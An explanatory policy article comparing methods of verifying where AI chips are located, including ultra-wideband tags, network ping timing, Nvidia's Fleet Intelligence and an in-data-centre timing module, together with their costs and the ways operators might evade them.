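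The deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the right country. Two days is long enough for air freight to cross a border, so Avellar and Grunewald also suggest requiring an established shipping company. They warn that staff would have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers when the parcels arrived. A returned chip shows that the chip exists and is the right one, which a UWB tag alone can't, but it doesn't show which room the chip came from.

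**Cameras** can monitor the site between visits. In the Super Micro case, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the other broker preparing the replicas before the inspectors arrived, but the inspectors apparently didn't have the footage. Operator-supplied video is weaker evidence because AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a compliant hall. Avellar and Grunewald suggest encrypted streams controlled by the auditor, cryptographically authenticated cameras, and unscripted requests during the session, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. Nuclear inspectors also combine cameras with laser scanners that detect movement across a boundary, so a cheat would have to defeat both. The scanners would complement UWB well because they detect even untagged objects leaving.

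**Supply-chain records** can reveal chips that no inspector has seen. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. Even a perfect check of that equipment would have missed the other 50,000 or so.

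A gap in the records doesn't prove that the chips went to China. Nvidia said its visits had confirmed the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be", and later that it had identified "substantially" all of them, according to a summary of the reporting by Crypto News Navigator. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected warehouses, but declined to say whether the chips there accounted for the gap. Records can also be false, as the Super Micro leases allegedly were. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as weak on their own.

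**Power measurements** can help detect missing chips. If an operator claims to be running 10,000 accelerators but the building draws only enough electricity for 6,000, the operator would need to explain the gap. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters and other sensors to check that the computing an operator reports accounts for the site's full capacity. A meter can't identify the chips that use the power, so it can't replace a check on serial numbers or keys.

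People may be the hardest thing in the building for an operator to control. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively ready to use because they need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. Emptying a hall takes a lot of people, so many would be in a position to report it.

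### Iraq and the sites that nobody declared

None of the checks inside a declared hall can find an undeclared one. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors checked the nuclear material and facilities that Iraq had declared while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme. The extent of that programme became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to the agency's reliance on mechanical, facility-by-facility inspections. The IAEA later adopted what it calls the state-level approach, in which it adapts inspections to everything it knows about a country's nuclear capabilities.

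A more precise instrument at the declared sites would not have changed the result in Iraq, and UWB at declared sites would likewise not find chips hidden elsewhere. Baker and colleagues treat checking for hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips as a separate task, for which they suggest intelligence agencies, satellite images and whistleblowers.

Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit for reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, and says the method might fail below that. By the same ratio, the 2,000 undeclared accelerators next door in the opening treaty example would use about 2 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary industrial tenant.

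Public records leave large gaps as well. Researchers at Epoch AI had located the data centres that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The researchers had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but ownership doesn't show where the chips are. The search covered only large facilities and public sources, so a government with intelligence agencies should do better. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect that, if dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips, the search for hidden capacity will be the first part of an agreement to fail.

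They are more hopeful about chips that haven't been made yet. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, so inspectors could follow each new accelerator from the factory to a declared hall. If that worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That search could still be large. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025.

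## Timing over the data network instead of radio

Most exported AI chips go to data centres where no inspector will install a UWB anchor. For these chips, policy researchers favour timing messages over the internet, the "ping-based" checks in the June text of the Chip Security Act. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it, and the server times the round trip. Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that if a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, a quick reply means officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

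CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, recommends a central system of this kind, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. The CSET researchers consider it the most robust and feasible option, but they think the "significant shortcomings" of location checks have received too little attention.

### How a round trip becomes a distance

The exchange works roughly as follows.

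1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark and identifies itself with a certificate that its manufacturer installed.
2. The landmark sends a fresh random challenge and notes the time.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns it.
4. The landmark checks the signature and works out how long the exchange took.
5. Other landmarks do the same, and the verifier combines their results.

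In an implementation outline from IAPS, each landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time. Congestion can only delay replies, so the shortest time gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance. It is safe to use if the chip signs every reply, because nobody can guess a signature in advance. Brands and Chaum's verifier has to use the slowest round instead, because a cheat can guess a single bit and reply before the challenge arrives.

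The landmark halves the round-trip time to get the one-way time *T*, in milliseconds. The chip is then at most 200*T* kilometres away if the signal travels at the speed of light in fibre, or 300*T* kilometres if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum.

Only the vacuum figure is a physical limit, because an operator doesn't have to use ordinary glass fibre the whole way. Radio links, lasers between satellites and the hollow fibres in one of the quantum experiments all carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum. The fibre limit therefore holds only if the signal takes no route faster than ordinary fibre. Otherwise, the chip could be up to one and a half times as far away as that limit.

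Brass and Aarne at IAPS illustrate the method with a landmark in Osaka and real network measurements. The table's last column applies the speed of light in a vacuum to their figures.

| Where the chip is | One-way time to Osaka | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | About 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | About 7,270 km |

The reply from Tokyo shows that the chip isn't in China if the signal is assumed to travel at fibre speed, but not if it could travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, because Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka. An honest owner in Tokyo would then fail the check. After some experiments with real network times, Brass and Aarne expect chips with honestly reported locations to fail quite often under the vacuum limit, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases". A closer landmark would help, and they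 left Tokyo without one only to illustrate the problem.

The slow reply from Shanghai doesn't prove that the chip is in China either, so all a regulator gets is a reason to investigate.

These times are for ordinary pings between data centres, which include no signature. Each millisecond spent signing would add 100 km to the limit at fibre speed and 150 km at vacuum speed.

Indirect internet routes make the distance estimates even less precise. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 km, although the straight-line distance is about 7,500 km. The average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away.

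Landmarks can correct for this by timing messages to one another and learning how far a message usually travels in a given time. The IAPS outline suggests a curve that covers about 95% of such measurements. It cites research that located machines to within 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks. But the curve describes normal traffic, so the result is an estimate, and someone with an unusually fast connection can make that estimate wrong.

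### Tests on real chips

At least one start-up has tried the method on an Nvidia H100. It located the chip to within 500 km by programming it to ping Google data centres around the world, according to Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct*. That is precise enough to tell Singapore from mainland China, but not Gdańsk from Kaliningrad. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary.

In their tests on rented GPUs, Alpay and Alpay used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices called probes. Owners report their probes' locations. For a B200, 169 probes around the world measured the round-trip time to the machine. One recorded a time that was physically impossible from its registered location, so the researchers discarded it. The nearest probe got an answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 km of it at fibre speed. Together, the probes placed the B200 within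 44 km of its claimed data centre.

For a V100, 167 probes gave a result of 270 km. The nearest useful probe was farther away and could limit the distance only to 298 km. Both tests ruled out all 11 decoy sites.

In an earlier, less successful test, only 30 of 48 landmarks produced a measurement, and the tightest limit was 3,168 km. The results ruled out nine decoys but couldn't rule out Reykjavik for a machine in Sofia. The decoys included Sydney, Tokyo and New York, so most were easy to reject. Testing a decoy 100 km from the true site would better show how the method would perform near a border.

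The 44 km result also has limits as evidence of where a chip is. It assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the nearest probe's distance limit would grow from 79 to about 118 km. More importantly, the B200 GPU didn't sign the timed replies. They came from an open network port on the host computer, while a separate program took the GPU's fingerprint. The test therefore located the host computer without proving that the GPU was in it.

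### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers install it to monitor their GPUs' power use, temperature and health. It was optional at first. Tom's Hardware reported that the software can show where the hardware is but can't switch it off, even if Nvidia discovers that somebody smuggled it to China.

The tool is now generally available, according to a daily.dev summary of an Nvidia blog post. It includes a cryptographic check of the GPU's integrity, which currently works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Converge Digest reports that the tool is free for GPU operators and that Nvidia has released the code of the program that runs on their machines, so outsiders can examine it.

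On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That coverage is still small, since Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by late 2025.

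The announcement doesn't explain how Fleet Intelligence finds a GPU's location or how precisely. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a method based on communication delays with servers run by Nvidia. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, says the tool could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but wouldn't say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

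Without published measurements, nobody outside the company can compare the tool with the B200 and H100 tests. The new requirement may still be useful, because a neocloud that stops reporting gives Nvidia a reason to ask why.

### How an operator could mislead a landmark

Adding delay is the simplest way to interfere. Brass and Aarne cite experiments by Gill and others (2010) in which added delay moved a machine's estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. Smaller moves were harder to detect.

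These attacks work on position estimates. Brass and Aarne suggest that the regulator instead set a time limit and treat a chip's location as unproven if its reply is late. Added delay can then only make the operator fail. However, honest chips with slow connections also fail, and somebody has to investigate them.

Faster private connections are a more serious problem, because methods calibrated on ordinary internet traffic assume that the operator doesn't have a much better line. Companies can lease "dark fibre", unused cable already in the ground, and Brass and Aarne doubt that the price would stop a determined adversary. A direct private line can make a chip seem closer than the calibration curve allows, though it can't beat the limit set by the speed of light in fibre. Brass and Aarne found no published calculation of how much an adversary could gain this way.

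Messages can beat the fibre limit only by travelling over radio or laser links, and switching between those links and fibre adds some delay. Regulators could look for such links by checking the route messages take, with help from internet providers. They could also use the vacuum limit instead and accept more failures.

An adversary who controls landmarks can falsify their reports without needing a fast connection. In work by Jiang and others (2021), cited by Brass and Aarne, false reports from a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. Putting landmarks close to the places that regulators worry about improves precision, but it also makes them easier to reach for the people most likely to tamper with them.

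Proposals differ on who should run the landmarks. CSET recommends a trusted third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. Avellar and Grunewald would leave the job to chip manufacturers, which is also how Nvidia is building its system. A manufacturer knows its chips best, but it also earns money from the customers it would be checking.

A plain relay helps the operator no more here than it does with radio. Security depends on which component signs. In the IAPS outline, the server's main processor handles the exchange because most GPUs can't. That processor must only be able to pass on what the GPU has signed, without access to the GPU's key. Newer products that put both processors together leave less room for this.

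Avellar and Grunewald note that network timing would also miss any diversion between export and installation, because a chip in a crate or a warehouse can't answer a challenge.

Brass and Aarne think the method would deter many well-funded adversaries and occasionally catch others, though they don't expect it to work every time. They compare it to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. If the chip registry they want existed, an operator who hoped to hide a move reliably would probably need chips registered within several hundred kilometres of where the chips really are, so chips registered in Canada would be of little use to a buyer in South Africa.

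### What network timing costs

Brass and Aarne estimate that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They think several dozen landmarks would be enough to cover the world. Each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to host and maintain. They call these figures extremely tentative. At those prices, 36 landmarks would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years.

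Avellar and Grunewald give a much higher figure for the landmarks, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus up to $1 million to develop the firmware. They credit these numbers to Brass and Aarne, whose report doesn't contain them, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Even $12.5 million is only 0.5% of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case.

CSET also compared the costs of network timing and physical inspections. Feldgoise told Tavenner that his team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than network timing. Inspectors have to travel to every site, while querying another chip from a landmark costs almost nothing extra. The comparison assumes that the aim is to generate leads about smuggling. A treaty inspector facing a state that can extract keys might value a visit more.

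Protecting those keys better would take time as well as money. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure beside each chip would take one to two years to develop, and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips.

### Foster's module inside the data centre

A landmark in another city can't tell neighbouring sites apart. Foster's trusted sentinel module is in effect a landmark inside the data centre, connected to its internal network by fibre. His 10-microsecond deadline for a signed reply limits the chip's distance to

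½ × 300 metres per microsecond × 10 microseconds = 1,500 metres.

The module would query the GPUs one at a time. Foster gives the example of a data centre with 100,000 GPUs. At 10 microseconds each, querying them all would take one second.

The attraction for an inspector is that the accelerator itself signs the timed reply, so there is no separate tag that somebody could remove.

A GPU may not be able to answer in 10 microseconds. If 200 metres of fibre separate the module from the GPU, the signal spends 2 microseconds travelling there and back. That leaves 8 microseconds for the network switches, the server's main processor and the signature. Foster says that data-centre networks can get the information out of a GPU in less than a microsecond, but he gave no measurements in his talk.

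We found no published figure for how long a data-centre GPU takes to sign a challenge, so his time limit is untested. Tee and Happel measured 2.9 seconds for a fingerprint, which is a much longer task. The table shows how much the signing time matters.

| Time until the signed reply arrives | Greatest possible distance |
|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 1.5 km |
| 100 microseconds | 15 km |
| 1 millisecond | 150 km |
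| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km |

If signing takes a millisecond, the module in the building is less precise than the distant probes that located the B200. Subtracting a typical signing time would be safe only if no chip could sign faster than that. Keeping the signature out of the timed part, as Brands and Chaum did, would require a special circuit, whereas Foster's proposal relies on the keys and signing functions that GPUs already have.

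A faster reply would make the module more precise. Petrie and colleagues say the precision could be very high if the landmark is very close to the device. They also suggest that the device could measure its own distance from the landmark and reveal only that it is in a permitted area, which might appeal to states that don't want to disclose where their chips are.

The module has the same weakness as a UWB anchor, because it shows only that the chips are near the module. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a related idea in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm one another's presence. A smuggler could still defeat this check by moving all the systems together. Remote landmarks could check which country the module is in by timing its replies, but they would not detect a move of a few kilometres if the module and chips moved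 together.

### Landmarks, wires and radio compared

The table assumes that nobody has copied the chip's key, which would defeat all three methods.

| | Network landmarks | Local wired module | UWB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Tens to hundreds of kilometres | 1.5 km if the chip replies in 10 microseconds (untested) | Decimetres with a clear path; metres if the path is blocked or under attack |
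| New hardware | Several dozen servers worldwide, none in the data centre | One module per data centre | Anchors in every hall, and a tag and seal on every server |
| Who must be trusted on site | Nobody | Whoever guards the module | Whoever guards the anchors and checks the seals |
| Main failure | Honest replies are too slow to rule out a forbidden country | Signing takes too long, or somebody moves the module | Somebody separates the tag from the accelerator |

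Radio ranging would add very little for export controls. They depend on which country a chip is in, and network timing can determine that in most places without anyone entering the building. Where a border is too close for network timing to determine the country, adding a nearby landmark server would probably help more than installing radio anchors throughout the data hall.

Timing over the data network may also be a better way than radio to check a site. If GPUs can sign replies quickly enough, one module that times them would be far simpler to install and guard than anchors throughout the hall and thousands of tags. The timing couldn't distinguish the declared hall from the building next door, but it could show that the chips hadn't been moved to another city.

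UWB has an advantage over wired timing at the scale of a room or rack. Even with a perfect chip, a wired module would struggle at that scale because it measures the route through the cables. Suppose a GPU is 10 metres from the module, but the cable between them is 100 metres long. The signal takes a microsecond to go there and back, so the timing shows only that the GPU is within 150 metres. The operator also decides where the cables run. A UWB pulse crosses the room directly if nothing blocks it, so several anchors can show which part of the hall a tag is in.

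Radio would therefore help a treaty inspector check between visits that declared servers were still in their declared racks, in a way that neither kind of network timing can. The inspector would still need the seals, but a wired module could limit what an operator gained by breaking one. If the accelerator also had to sign within 10 microseconds, it could be no more than 1.5 km from the module, even if its tag had been left in the rack.
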